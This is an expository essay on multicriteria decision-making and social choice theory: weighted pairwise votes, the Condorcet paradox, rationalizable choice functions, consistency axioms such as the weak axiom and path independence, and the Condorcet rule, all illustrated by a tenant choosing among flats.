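# Choosing by several criteria: weighted votes, the Condorcet rule and maximising a transitive relation

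## Criteria, menus and choice functions

Multicriteria choice is the problem of deciding between options that differ in more than one respect. A tenant looking for a flat cares about the rent, the light and the journey to work, and the flat that does best on one of these often does badly on another. The tenant needs to turn several rankings of the flats into one decision. Decision theory, the study of how choosers do or should decide, takes many of its methods for this from social choice theory, which studies how a group combines its members' preferences. The methods carry over almost mechanically. In *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny move between the fields by replacing "voter" with "criterion" and "candidate" with "action".

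Economists usually describe a chooser instead as someone who has a single ranking of all the options and takes the highest-ranked one available. A tenant who uses three criteria sometimes chooses just as a tenant with a single ranking would, but sometimes no single ranking fits the tenant's choices. We need some definitions to tell the two cases apart, and three flats, x, y and z, are enough to illustrate them.

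### Menus, choices and relations

A menu is a non-empty set of options from which someone has to choose. Three flats give seven menus: the full set, the three pairs, and the three single flats. The smaller menus matter because flats go off the market, and a method of choosing should give an answer for whatever is left.

A choice function assigns to each menu a non-empty set of options chosen from it. For the menu {x, y}, it gives {x} if the tenant would take x over y, and {x, y} if the tenant would be happy with either, so the definition allows ties. In *Arrovian independence and the aggregation of choice functions*, Kretz and Puppe (2025) represent a choice function as a list that records, for each menu and each option in it, a yes or no to whether the chooser may take that option from that menu.

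So far, the choice from one menu does not restrict the choice from another. A tenant could take x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from all three, and that would still be a choice function. Each pair allows three choices (either flat or both) and the full menu allows seven, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 choice functions on three flats.

The single ranking is a relation, read as "at least as good as". It is complete when, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive when, for any options x, y and z, if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. In the strict part of the relation, x is strictly better than y when x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. Two options tie when each is at least as good as the other.

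A choice function is rational, in the technical sense, if there is a complete and transitive relation under which it picks exactly the best options from every menu. Such choices need not be wise, so a tenant who always takes the darkest and most expensive flat can be rational in this sense. The condition is still demanding, since only 13 of the 189 choice functions on three flats are rational, one for each way to rank the flats with ties allowed.

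The natural way to check whether a choice function comes from a ranking is to look at its choices from two-option menus. The base relation holds between x and y when x is among the options chosen from {x, y}. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong, 2022) traces this relation to Herzberger's 1973 work. The relation is always complete, because a choice function must pick something from every pair, but it need not be transitive. Even a transitive base relation may fail to account for choices from larger menus, since the definition of a choice function does not require them to agree with the choices from pairs.

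### Criteria and their categories

Suppose the tenant has collected these facts.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Direct sun per day | Journey to work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 800 | 1 hour | 25 minutes |
| y | 900 | 5 hours | 40 minutes |
| z | 1,000 | 3 hours | 15 minutes |

An attribute, such as rent, does not by itself rank the options. Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, uses "attribute" mostly for a descriptive feature, such as a car's horsepower, and "criterion" for a scale on which options count as better or worse. Rent becomes a criterion once a tenant counts lower rent as better.

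A criterion is an ordering of the options in one respect. It sorts them into categories, where two options share a category if the same options rank above both of them and the same options rank below both. Rent puts each flat in its own category in the figures above. A less demanding tenant might ask only whether a flat gets at least two hours of sun. That criterion has two categories, with y and z in the better one and x in the worse one, and it does not rank y against z.

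The economist Michael Mandler, whose work makes most use of this distinction, defines a criterion broadly. In *Coarse, efficient decision-making* (Mandler 2018), it is any relation under which two options are never each better than the other. It may leave some pairs unranked, and it may even be cyclic. *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage* (Mandler 2016) gives the example of car colours, with blue better than red, red better than yellow and yellow better than blue. Each of the tenant's three criteria simply ranks the options from best to worst, so any trouble must come from the way the tenant combines them.

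### The weighted vote on a pair

One simple way to combine criteria is to hold an election among them, two options at a time. Take any pair of options x and y and number the criteria 1 to N. Criterion i contributes a score sᵢ(x, y), which is +1 if x is better on that criterion, −1 if y is better, and 0 if the criterion does not separate them. Each criterion also has a weight wᵢ, a positive number for how much it matters. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. In the weighted vote, x is at least as good as y when the sum is not negative:

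w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_N s_N(x, y) ≥ 0.

Swapping x and y turns every +1 into −1 and every −1 into +1, so the sum for y against x is the negative of the sum for x against y. At least one of the two sums must be zero or more, so the relation the vote defines is complete, whatever the weights.

Suppose the tenant compares x with z, giving rent a weight of 4, light 2 and the commute 1. Flat x is cheaper, which contributes +4. Flat z has more light, which contributes −2, and a shorter commute, which contributes −1. The total is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so x wins, although z is better on two of the three criteria. With equal weights of 1, the total would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and z would win.

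The size of a difference does not affect the weighted vote. Flat x is 200 a month cheaper than z, though a saving of 5 would also have scored +4. This loses information, which somebody who cares about exact trade-offs will dislike. But the tenant needs only a ranking on each criterion and a set of weights, and never has to decide how many minutes on a train are worth a hundred a month.

### Three criteria and a cycle

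Suppose now that all three criteria have the same weight. The flats rank x, y, z from best to worst on rent; y, z, x on light; and z, x, y on the commute. In pairwise votes, x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two criteria to one.

| Pair | Better on rent | Better on light | Better on commute | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x and y | x | y | x | x wins 2 to 1 |
| y and z | y | y | z | y wins 2 to 1 |
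| z and x | x | z | z | z wins 2 to 1 |

So x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. This is a cycle, a sequence of options in which each strictly beats the next and the last strictly beats the first. Although each criterion is transitive, the relation the vote produces is not. This is the Condorcet paradox of voting theory, with one person's criteria in place of the voters. Nurmi gives an example in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, comparing three universities on research, teaching and outside impact. Nurmi credits the point to May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), an early attack on the idea that a utility function (one number per option, higher meaning better) can represent people's preferences.

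The cycle can occur even when the weights are unequal. For these three rankings, x beats y as long as light weighs less than rent and commute together, y beats z as long as commute weighs less than rent and light together, and z beats x as long as rent weighs less than light and commute together. The votes therefore form a cycle whenever each criterion weighs less than the other two combined. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 give a cycle, but the earlier weights of 4, 2 and 1 do not, because rent outweighs the other two criteria together and the result is the rent ranking.

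When all three flats are on offer, each one loses to another, since z beats x, y beats z and x beats y. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe this as a failure of the preference to extend from pairs to larger sets, because a set in cyclical order has no best member.

Brandt and Dong note that every finite menu contains an option that nothing else in the menu strictly beats if and only if the relation has no cycles. If there are no cycles, we can start at any option in a finite menu and keep moving to one that beats the current option. We never return to an option we have already visited, so we must eventually stop at one that nothing in the menu beats. If there is a cycle, then in the menu made up of just its members, each option loses to the one before it.

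A choice function must still choose something from {x, y, z}, but no choice makes it rational. Any relation that accounted for all the choices would have to match the choices from pairs. Those choices form a cycle, so the relation could not be transitive. Declaring a three-way tie in the full menu does not help, because the choices from pairs contain no ties.

Some procedures hide the problem. The tenant might compare two flats and then compare the winner with the third. The flat that enters last then always wins, because x beats y but loses to z, z beats x but loses to y, and y beats z but loses to x. Bouyssou and colleagues use the same three rankings to show that in sequential voting, the order in which options are considered can entirely determine the outcome.

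Three strict rankings of three options can combine in 216 ways, and 12 of them, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. The risk grows with the number of rankings and options. For 25 voters and 11 candidates, Bouyssou and colleagues report a probability of about one half that no candidate beats all the others. Both figures treat every ranking as equally likely, which Bouyssou and colleagues call questionable. A tenant's rankings, for example, are hardly random, because cheap flats tend to be dark. Nurmi does not think a cycle needs to be resolved, and argues that a chooser with several criteria may reasonably have intransitive preferences.

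### Combining first or choosing first

The weighted vote merges the criteria into one relation before making a choice. Fishburn (1977), in *Multicriteria Choice Functions Based on Binary Relations*, calls methods that work this way pre-choice methods. Post-choice methods instead make a choice by each relation separately and then combine the chosen sets. There are also hybrids, and most of the methods do not assume that the relations are transitive.

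The simplest post-choice method is to keep every flat that is best on at least one criterion. From the full menu the tenant keeps x for its rent, y for its light and z for its commute. The tenant also keeps both flats from any pair, since each beats the other on some criterion. This removes the cycle, but the method cannot separate these flats at all. Its choices also do not always follow from a single ranking. Suppose there are only two criteria, one ranking the flats x, y, z and the other z, y, x. The tenant keeps both flats from {x, y} and both from {y, z}, because y beats each rival on one criterion and loses to it on the other. From all three flats the tenant keeps x and z but drops y, which is best on neither criterion. The choices from pairs suggest that y ties with both rivals, which contradicts the choice from the full menu.

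The order of the steps can change the decision even when the criteria and their priority stay the same. Houy and Tadenuma (2007), in *Lexicographic Compositions of Multiple Criteria for Decision Making*, compare two ways of giving one criterion priority over another. Restated with flats, their example now has rents of 900 for x, 950 for y and 1,000 for z. The tenant ignores differences under 100, so the only preference based on rent is for x over z. Flat x gets four hours of sun, y three and z five. The tenant ignores differences under two hours, so the only preference based on light is for z over y. Rent has priority, and light breaks ties.

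If the tenant first merges the criteria into one relation, x beats z on rent, and z beats y on light because rent does not separate them. The tenant takes x, the only unbeaten flat. If the tenant instead eliminates flats by rent and then by light, rent eliminates z. Light does not separate x from y, so both survive, y only because z, the one flat that would have beaten it, is already gone.

A choice function is rational if its choices from all menus maximise a single complete and transitive relation. This rules out both cycles in pairwise choices and choices from larger menus that do not follow from the pairwise ones, the two failures described so far. According to Mandler, a method based on criteria produces a rational choice function when every criterion has just two categories and the method satisfies some axioms modelled on weighted voting and the Condorcet rule, which links choices from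 larger menus to choices from pairs.

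## When choices can be explained by maximising a relation

With three flats, we can check whether a choice function is rational by trying each of the 13 rankings, including those with ties. With ten flats, there are more than 100 million rankings. A condition on the choices themselves would be much easier to check, and economists have worked on such conditions since the 1930s.

### From shopping baskets to menus

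In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to explain what consumers buy without using the idea of utility. He assumed only that a consumer who buys basket x when they could have afforded basket y never buys y when they could afford x. This is the original form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. According to *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2009), it gives almost all the standard results about demand but does not guarantee transitivity once there are three or more goods. Hendrik Houthakker solved this problem in 1950 by extending the axiom to chains. If a consumer reveals a preference for x over y, for y over z, and so on, they must never reveal a preference for the last basket over x. Houthakker also showed that a consumer who satisfies this stronger axiom acts as if maximising an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers matters,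 so the theory is formally equivalent to the utility theory it was meant to replace.

Consumers choose from a menu of all the baskets that cost no more than their income. Kenneth Arrow (1959) proposed that the theory should cover every finite menu, including menus of two or three options. Although shoppers never face a menu of exactly two baskets, Arrow argued that the weak axiom is appealing because of comparisons between two options. Covering every finite menu also makes the mathematics much simpler.

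### Six conditions on choices

Let us say that a chooser keeps an option from a menu if it is one of the options that the choice function gives for that menu. Most of the theory uses six conditions:

- Weak axiom: if x and y are both in two menus, and the chooser keeps x from one and y from the other, then the chooser keeps x from the other menu too.
- Alpha, or contraction consistency: if the chooser keeps x from a menu, the chooser also keeps x from any smaller menu that contains it.
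- Beta, or strong expansion consistency: suppose a menu grows, and the chooser keeps at least one of the old options from the larger menu. Then the chooser still keeps every option that they kept from the smaller one.
- Gamma, or expansion consistency: if the chooser keeps x from each of two menus, the chooser keeps x from their union.
- Aizerman condition: suppose a menu grows, and the chooser keeps none of the new options. Then the chooser still keeps every option that they kept before.
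- Path independence: the chooser can split a menu in two, choose from one part, and then choose from the survivors together with the other part. The result is the same as choosing from the whole menu at once.

A weaker version of beta covers only options that tie in the smaller menu. The two versions are equivalent whenever alpha holds. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, lists the stronger version above as Sen's "β(+)".

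Four tenants choosing among flats x, y and z break these conditions in different ways.

| Tenant | From {x, y} | From {y, z} | From {x, z} | From all three | Conditions broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwhelmed | x | y | x | x, y, z | alpha, path independence, weak axiom |
| Threshold | x, y | y, z | x | x, y | beta, weak axiom |
| Either-or | x, y | y, z | x, z | x, z | beta, gamma, weak axiom |
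| Merging | x, y | z | x | x | beta, Aizerman, path independence, weak axiom |

The overwhelmed tenant has a clear preference between any two flats but finds three too many to compare, so would accept any of them. Flat y is therefore acceptable from the full menu but is rejected in favour of x when z is removed, which violates alpha. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) use the same pattern of choices in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* as an example that satisfies gamma. Tyson's explanation for this sort of behaviour is that people perceive fewer of their own preferences as the menu grows.

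In Houy and Tadenuma's example, the threshold tenant chooses by rent alone, and only the difference between x and z is large enough to matter. The tenant keeps both y and z when those are the only two flats. When x becomes available, the tenant still keeps y but drops z, which breaks beta.

The either-or tenant has two opposed criteria and keeps any flat that is best on at least one of them. The tenant keeps flat y when choosing from either pair that contains it, but not when choosing from the full menu, so gamma fails.

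The merging tenant in the same example also considers light, so x beats z, z beats y, and x ties with y. The tenant keeps only x from all three flats. Without z the tenant keeps y as well, so the Aizerman condition fails. The order of viewings also affects which flats the tenant keeps. Choosing between y and z first eliminates y, and x then beats z, leaving only x. Choosing between x and z first eliminates z, and the tenant keeps both x and y.

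Scoring methods can break alpha too. Take the three rankings that formed a cycle earlier: x, y, z on rent; y, z, x on light; and z, x, y on the commute. Give light a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 2. On each criterion the best flat gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none, and each flat's score is the weighted sum of its points. With all three flats available, x scores 6, y scores 8 and z scores 7, so the tenant takes y. If z goes off the market, the better flat on each criterion gets one point and the other gets none, so x beats y by 4 to 3. Kretz and Puppe give this example with seven voters in place of the weighted criteria. The tenant could avoid the reversal by calculating the scores once, on the original three flats, and keeping them. The choices would then follow a single ranking, but the decision between x and y would depend on where z ranked, even after z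 had gone.

### The weak axiom is enough

A choice function that covers every non-empty menu from a finite set of options is rational if and only if it satisfies the weak axiom. This central theorem goes back to Arrow (1959) and Amartya Sen (1971), and Schenone (2023) calls it a foundational result in economic theory.

If a complete and transitive relation accounts for the choices, they satisfy the weak axiom. Suppose x and y are both in menus A and B, and the chooser keeps x from A and y from B. Then x is at least as good as y, because y was available in A, and y is at least as good as everything in B. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything in B, so the chooser also keeps x from B, as the weak axiom requires.

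Conversely, suppose the choices satisfy the weak axiom. We can use the base relation, which is defined by the choices from pairs and is always complete.

From a menu A of any size, the chooser keeps exactly the options that are best under the base relation. Suppose the chooser keeps x from A, and let y be any other option in A. The chooser keeps at least one of the two from {x, y}. If it is y, then the weak axiom, applied to A and {x, y}, implies that the chooser keeps x from the pair as well. Either way, x is at least as good as y. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything in A. The chooser keeps something from A, say y. Since the chooser keeps x from {x, y} and y from A, the weak axiom implies that the chooser keeps x from A.

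The last step is to show that the base relation is transitive. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. The chooser keeps at least one option from {x, y, z}. If they keep z, the weak axiom implies that they also keep y, since they keep y from {y, z}. If they keep y, the axiom implies that they also keep x, since they keep x from {x, y}. So they keep x from {x, y, z} in every case. We have already shown that an option the chooser keeps from a menu is at least as good as everything else in it, so x is at least as good as z.

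The proof uses two-option menus to define the relation and three-option menus to show that it is transitive. Choices from larger menus only have to agree with the relation, and the proof still works if some or all of those menus are missing. Sen showed in 1971 that Arrow did not need to assume choices from all finite menus. Only one relation can account for the choices, because any such relation has to match the choices from pairs.

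### When menus are missing

Without three-option menus, choices can satisfy the weak axiom even though no ranking explains them. Suppose a letting agent only ever shows a tenant two flats at a time, and the tenant takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. The weak axiom compares menus that share at least two options, and no two of these pairs do, so the choices satisfy it. But they form a cycle, so no ranking accounts for them. If the agent showed all three flats together, any choice the tenant made would break the weak axiom.

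Marcel Richter (1966) found the condition under which choices from any collection of menus can be explained by maximising a complete, transitive relation. An option x is directly revealed at least as good as y if the chooser keeps x from some menu that contains y, and indirectly revealed at least as good as y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. Richter's congruence axiom requires that if x is indirectly revealed at least as good as y, and the chooser keeps y from a menu that contains x, then the chooser keeps x from that menu too.

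The tenant with the letting agent violates the congruence axiom. The tenant's choices reveal that x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, so x is indirectly revealed at least as good as z. When choosing from {x, z}, the tenant keeps only z, but congruence requires keeping x as well.

A rational choice function must satisfy congruence, because any relation that accounts for the choices contains all the direct comparisons, and if it is transitive it contains the chains too. To prove the converse, Richter starts from the relation made up of all the chains, which is transitive and already accounts for the choices. This relation may be incomplete, because the chooser may never have compared some of the options, even indirectly. Richter then uses a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 to extend it to a complete and transitive relation without reversing any strict comparison.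 There is often more than one such extension. If a tenant takes x over y and z over y, and has never seen x and z together, then x can rank above z, below it or level with it.

The strong axiom, Samuelson's version of Houthakker's axiom, covers only chains of strict preferences, so when some menus are missing it can allow choices that no ranking explains. Suppose a tenant keeps both flats from {x, y} and both from {y, z}, but only z from {x, z}, and never sees all three together. The only strict preference is for z over x, and the tenant never keeps x when z is available, so the strong axiom holds. But the two ties imply that x is at least as good as z, so no ranking fits. Congruence rules out these choices because it also covers chains that include ties. The two conditions are equivalent when a consumer buys one basket at each set of prices, as consumer theory usually assumes.

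Hans Herzberger, whom Tyson quotes, thought that a choice function that meets a rationality condition only because some menus are missing has met it by gerrymandering. Sen argued in 1973 that the weak axiom, if we treat it as an axiom, should apply to all choices, not just those that markets happen to offer. This seems right for evaluating a method of choosing, since we can work out what the method would choose from any menu. It is less helpful to a researcher who has only a record of someone's past choices. The researcher doesn't know what the person would have chosen from menus they never faced, and so has to rely on congruence.

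### Weaker grades

Choices can fail the weak axiom and still have considerable structure. The table lists the main levels of structure, following Kretz and Puppe, when every menu from a finite set is available. The last column gives the number of the 189 choice functions on three flats that satisfy each condition.

| Conditions on choices | What the choices look like | Number out of 189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
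| Alpha | Some strict ranking has its top option among those kept from every menu | 49 |
| Alpha and gamma | The unbeaten options of a complete relation without cycles | 25 |
| Alpha and Aizerman (path independence) | The union of the best options of several strict rankings | 22 |
| Alpha, gamma and Aizerman | The unbeaten options of a complete and quasi-transitive relation | 19 |
| Alpha and beta (weak axiom) | The best options of a complete and transitive relation | 13 |
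| Alpha, with one option kept from each menu | The top option of a strict ranking | 6 |

Sen proved in 1971 that pairwise comparisons account for all the choices exactly when alpha and gamma both hold. By alpha, an option that the chooser keeps from a menu also survives every pairwise comparison within that menu. By gamma, an option that survives all its pairwise comparisons survives in the full menu, since the menu is the union of those pairs. So the chooser keeps the options that nothing else in the menu strictly beats. These strict comparisons can't form a cycle, because the chooser has to keep something from every menu. Brandt and Harrenstein note that once alpha holds, choices from pairs and choices from menus of all sizes give the same relation.

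The merging tenant belongs to this grade. The tenant's strict preference is not transitive, because x beats z and z beats y, but x does not beat y. A relation is quasi-transitive when its strict part is transitive, even if ties are not. The Aizerman condition rules out cases like the merging tenant. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. By alpha, the chooser can keep only x from all three. Removing y leaves {x, z}, and the Aizerman condition implies that the chooser keeps only x from this pair, so x beats z.

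The threshold tenant's relation is quasi-transitive but not transitive, because x ties with y and y ties with z, yet x beats z. Beta rules this out and also makes gamma and the Aizerman condition redundant. For gamma, suppose the chooser keeps x from each of two menus. The chooser must keep something from their union, and that option belongs to at least one of the menus, so by beta the chooser also keeps x from the union. The Aizerman condition follows because a chooser who keeps none of the new options must keep at least one of the old ones.

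Alpha and beta together imply the weak axiom. Suppose the chooser keeps x from A and y from B, and both menus contain x and y. By alpha, the chooser keeps both x and y from {x, y}. Since they keep y from B, by beta they keep x from B too. Alpha alone is enough if the chooser always keeps just one option, as Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022) note when presenting Sen's results in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*.

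Alpha alone guarantees only that some ranking exists whose highest option in each menu is one the chooser keeps. To build the ranking, we put first any option the chooser keeps from the full set, remove it, put second any option they keep from the rest, and continue until nothing is left. Just before we remove the first of a menu's options, the remaining set contains the whole menu. The chooser keeps that option from the remaining set, so by alpha they also keep it from the menu. Kretz and Puppe state this result as an equivalence, but the converse does not hold with the definitions above. The overwhelmed tenant always keeps the highest-ranked flat available in the ranking x, y, z, but breaks alpha.

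All the grades in the table include alpha, which rules out strict cycles in pairwise choices. If a menu consists of the options in a cycle, the chooser must choose at least one of them, and alpha then requires that option to be chosen even when it is paired with the one that beats it. So a tenant whose weighted votes form a cycle does not reach even the weakest grade. Holliday and colleagues raise a related problem for elections. When three voters' rankings form a cycle, a method that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally must declare a three-way tie. Alpha then requires both candidates in any pair to be chosen, but majority rule chooses only one.

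### Choosing the best of several orderings

The grade based on path independence is especially relevant to choice by criteria. The either-or tenant does not maximise any relation but follows a simple procedure, keeping whatever is best on at least one criterion. Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevskii showed that path-independent choices always have this form. Aizerman and Malishevskii (1981), *Some aspects of the general theory of best option choice*, argue for moving beyond rules that rest on pairwise comparisons of options.

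We can prove the result with the ranking procedure we used for alpha. Suppose first that the chooser keeps the top option from each of several strict rankings. An option that tops a ranking still tops it when other options are removed from the menu, so alpha holds. If options are added to the menu and none of them tops any ranking, the top option of each ranking stays the same, so the Aizerman condition holds.

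Now suppose that alpha and the Aizerman condition hold. At each step of the ranking procedure we may have a choice of which option to remove next, so the procedure can produce several rankings. We already know that the top option of any menu in each of these rankings is one that the chooser keeps. We still need to show that every option x the chooser keeps from a menu A comes top of A in at least one of them. We start with the full set and repeatedly remove an option outside A that the chooser would keep from what is left, until there is none. The chooser then keeps only options in A from the remaining set. By the Aizerman condition, the chooser keeps x from that set too, so we can remove x next, which ranks it above everything else in A.

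In an example with a middling option, a tenant does not know whether their new job will require them to go to the office every day or let them work from home. They score each flat out of ten for each possibility.

| Flat | Score if travelling daily | Score if working from home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x, a studio by the station | 10 | 0 |
| y, a small flat in the suburbs | 4 | 4 |
| z, a house in a village | 0 | 10 |

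The tenant keeps any flat that would be best in at least one of the two situations. The scores rank the flats in the same two ways as the either-or tenant's criteria, so the choices are the same. The tenant keeps both flats from every pair, as if all three were tied, but drops y from the full menu.

If the tenant is drawing up a shortlist and will learn about the job before signing a lease, it makes sense to drop y, because x or z will turn out better whatever happens. If the tenant has to sign now, the case for dropping y is weaker. Suppose y scored 6 in each situation. It would then have the highest average score, 6 against 5 for each of the others, but the tenant would still drop it, because the rule uses only the two orderings and these would stay the same. Whether it is reasonable to drop a compromise option depends on what the choice is for, which the axioms do not cover.

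Menus of three are needed to recover the two orderings from the tenant's choices, because the choices from pairs all follow the same pattern. According to a summary on the UC Irvine website (2019), the economist Kopylov showed that if k orderings are enough to explain path-independent choices, a smallest set of them can be found from menus of at most k + 1 options. For k = 1, menus of two are enough, which fits the fact that pairwise choices fully determine a strict ranking. When two orderings are needed, the choices determine them uniquely in at least 95% of cases. The flat example is one of these cases, since the only pair of strict rankings that fits is x, y, z and z, y, x.

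### The last apple

All of these conditions compare choices from different menus and treat an option as the same thing in every menu. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that the idea of judging choices purely by how they fit with each other is "essentially confused". In his best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura reproduce, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one when there are two. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the second. The guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}, which breaks alpha and the weak axiom. There is nothing wrong with this behaviour, and it makes sense once we know the rule of politeness.

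Bossert and Suzumura also give an older example, from Luce and Raiffa (1957), in which the chooser learns something from the menu. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered salmon or steak, and chooses salmon because he is unsure about the place. The waiter then returns to say that there are also snails and frogs' legs, which the man hates. He switches to steak, because only a good restaurant would be likely to serve them. The longer menu changed his opinion of this restaurant's steak, not of steak in general.

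One reply is to describe the options in more detail. Brandt and Harrenstein discuss a modest person who will not take the largest piece of cake, and suggest that this person is choosing between combinations of a piece and the pieces left for others. Similarly, taking an apple and leaving none is a different option from taking an apple and leaving one, so the guest never faced the same options twice and the choices do not conflict. In the restaurant, the man chose between salmon and a risky steak in one case, and between salmon and a safer steak in the other. On this view, a breach of the weak axiom may only mean that the model omits something the chooser cares about.

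The trouble is that we can always redescribe the options so that the weak axiom holds. Suppose we label every option with the menu it came from, so that "x from {x, y}" and "x from {x, y, z}" are different options. No two menus then share an option, so the weak axiom can never fail. We can even find a relation that explains any choices, by putting all the options that the chooser keeps in one category and all the others in a lower one. Bossert and Suzumura similarly point out that if preferences may change with the menu in any way at all, assuming that people maximise them has no consequences for behaviour.

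Redescribing the options also removes menus that the Arrow–Sen theorem requires. For example, no host can offer a guest a choice between taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another behind. With many pairs and triples missing, we have to use congruence instead. Congruence is easier to satisfy when menus overlap less, so finer descriptions save the axiom by reducing what it rules out.

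A more promising approach is to state the outside rule in advance and then look for a relation. Bossert and Suzumura do this by listing the options that a norm forbids in each menu, and requiring the chosen options to be at least as good as all the others that the norm allows. For the dinner guest, the norm forbids taking the last apple, and ranking any apple above nothing then explains both choices. The approach would still fail if the guest took an apple from a basket of two but refused one from a basket of three, because neither the rule about the last apple nor any ranking would explain those choices. I think a good redescription should use a reason that we can state before seeing the choices, and should rule out some choices that the person could have made.

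Sen's objection has less force when a tenant's criteria are fixed orderings of the flats. The order of x and y on rent, light and commute is the same whether or not z is available. When z goes off the market, the tenant who scores flats by rank switches from y to x only because the points depend on the menu. A tenant who cares about the menu itself, such as one who would feel greedy taking the largest flat on offer, needs a criterion that ranks flats together with the menus they come from.

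## The Condorcet rule and what it settles

The weak axiom compares choices from menus of every size, while the Condorcet rule relates the choice from a large menu to the choices from its pairs. This makes it much easier to check whether a choice function is rational, but the rule doesn't determine the choice from a menu whose pairwise choices form a cycle.

A Condorcet winner is an option that the chooser keeps, alone or tied, in a choice between it and any other single option in the menu. A choice function obeys the Condorcet rule if it selects exactly the Condorcet winners from every menu that has any. When the tenant gives rent a weight of 4, light 2 and the journey 1, flat x wins the weighted vote against y and against z, so the rule requires the tenant to choose x from the three. When the criteria have equal weights, each flat loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner and the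 rule allows any choice.

Mandler's 2018 definition of choice by weighted voting includes the Condorcet rule. If any options lose no weighted vote within the menu, the chooser keeps those options. The definition leaves all other cases open.

### Conditions that resemble the rule

The name comes from voting theory, where Condorcet consistency requires a voting method to elect any candidate who beats each of the others head to head. Holliday and colleagues use the 2000 presidential election in Florida as an example of plurality voting failing this test. Polling suggests that Gore would have beaten Bush in a two-way contest, but he lost with Nader in the race.

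Condorcet consistency is a condition on a voting method, which must produce a result for any set of ballots. The Condorcet rule is a condition on a single choice function and involves no ballots or criteria. A tenant could choose from each pair by weighted vote, by gut feeling or by asking a friend, and the rule would apply in the same way.

Condorcet consistency also covers only candidates who win every contest outright. Theorists have extended it in several ways to candidates who win or tie every contest. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, define a weak version in which such a candidate must be among those chosen. Barberà and Bossert (2023), in *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers*, describe one in which the method must choose only such candidates but may leave some out. Brandt and Harrenstein consider methods that choose exactly these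 candidates, which is the closest counterpart to the Condorcet rule.

The differences are large even with three flats. The table shows how many of the 189 choice functions satisfy each version.

| Requirement | Number out of 189 |
| --- | --- |
| If one option beats every other, keep it alone | 135 |
| Keep at least the Condorcet winners | 93 |
| If there are Condorcet winners, keep only options from among them | 63 |
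| If there are Condorcet winners, keep exactly those (the Condorcet rule) | 39 |

Two of the tenants from the previous section show why the rule needs both halves. The overwhelmed tenant prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, but keeps all three flats from the full menu, although only x is a Condorcet winner. The either-or tenant ties every pair, so all three flats are Condorcet winners, but keeps only x and z. Neither tenant is rational. The threshold and merging tenants obey the full rule but are not rational either, because their base relations are not transitive.

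Barberà and Bossert object to counting as a winner a candidate who ties every contest, because that candidate is both a weak winner, who loses no contest, and a weak loser, who wins none. If two voters disagree about two candidates, the candidates tie, so a method cannot both choose only weak winners and reject all weak losers. Barberà and Bossert propose that a winner should also have to beat at least one rival outright.

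The objection matters less for a single chooser. The Condorcet rule does not tell the tenant to reject losers, and a ranking with ties would recommend keeping both of two tied flats. The proposed change would also make the threshold tenant, who takes x over z and ties y with both, violate gamma. Only x has an outright win, so the tenant would drop y from the full menu despite keeping it in both of its pairs.

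Gamma, or expansion consistency, is easy to confuse with the Condorcet rule. Applied repeatedly to pairs, it requires the chooser to keep every Condorcet winner, which is the "at least" half of the rule, but it does not exclude other options. On three flats it requires nothing more. With four flats, gamma can also apply where the Condorcet rule does not. Suppose x, y and z form a cycle, the tenant takes x from those three, and x also beats a fourth flat. Gamma then requires the tenant to keep x from all four, although the Condorcet rule does not apply because every flat loses to another. Holliday and colleagues note that several established voting methods, including minimax and ranked pairs, are Condorcet consistent but break even a weakened form of gamma.

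### The weaker wording is not enough

In the 2016 summary of the theory, Mandler requires only that a Condorcet winner be among the options chosen. This would let a tenant keep too many flats. Suppose the tenant asks whether a flat costs at most 850 a month and whether it costs at most 950, with one vote for each question. Flat x costs 800, y costs 900 and z costs 1,000. So x beats y by one vote to none, y beats z by one to none, and x beats z by two to none. Flat x is the Condorcet winner, but the requirement would still allow the tenant to choose all three.

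Suppose the tenant keeps both x and y from the full menu. The only Condorcet winner is x, which the tenant keeps, so the choices satisfy the 2016 wording. They also satisfy Mandler's axioms for combining criteria, because those axioms restrict only choices from pairs. But the tenant keeps y from three flats and rejects it when only x and y are left, which breaks alpha. So the 2016 claim that these conditions make choices rational is false as worded. The 2018 paper requires the chooser to keep exactly the Condorcet winners, and its proof relies on this. Brandt and Dong use the same pattern of choices to illustrate gamma without alpha.

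### Reducing large menus to pairs

Let a choice function cover every finite menu and obey the Condorcet rule. Two results follow.

1. The choice function is rational if and only if its base relation is transitive.
2. The choice function maximises some complete relation, in the sense that the chooser keeps exactly the options that nothing else in the menu beats, if and only if the base relation has no cycle of strict wins.

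Both proofs rely on the earlier point that only the base relation can account for the choices.

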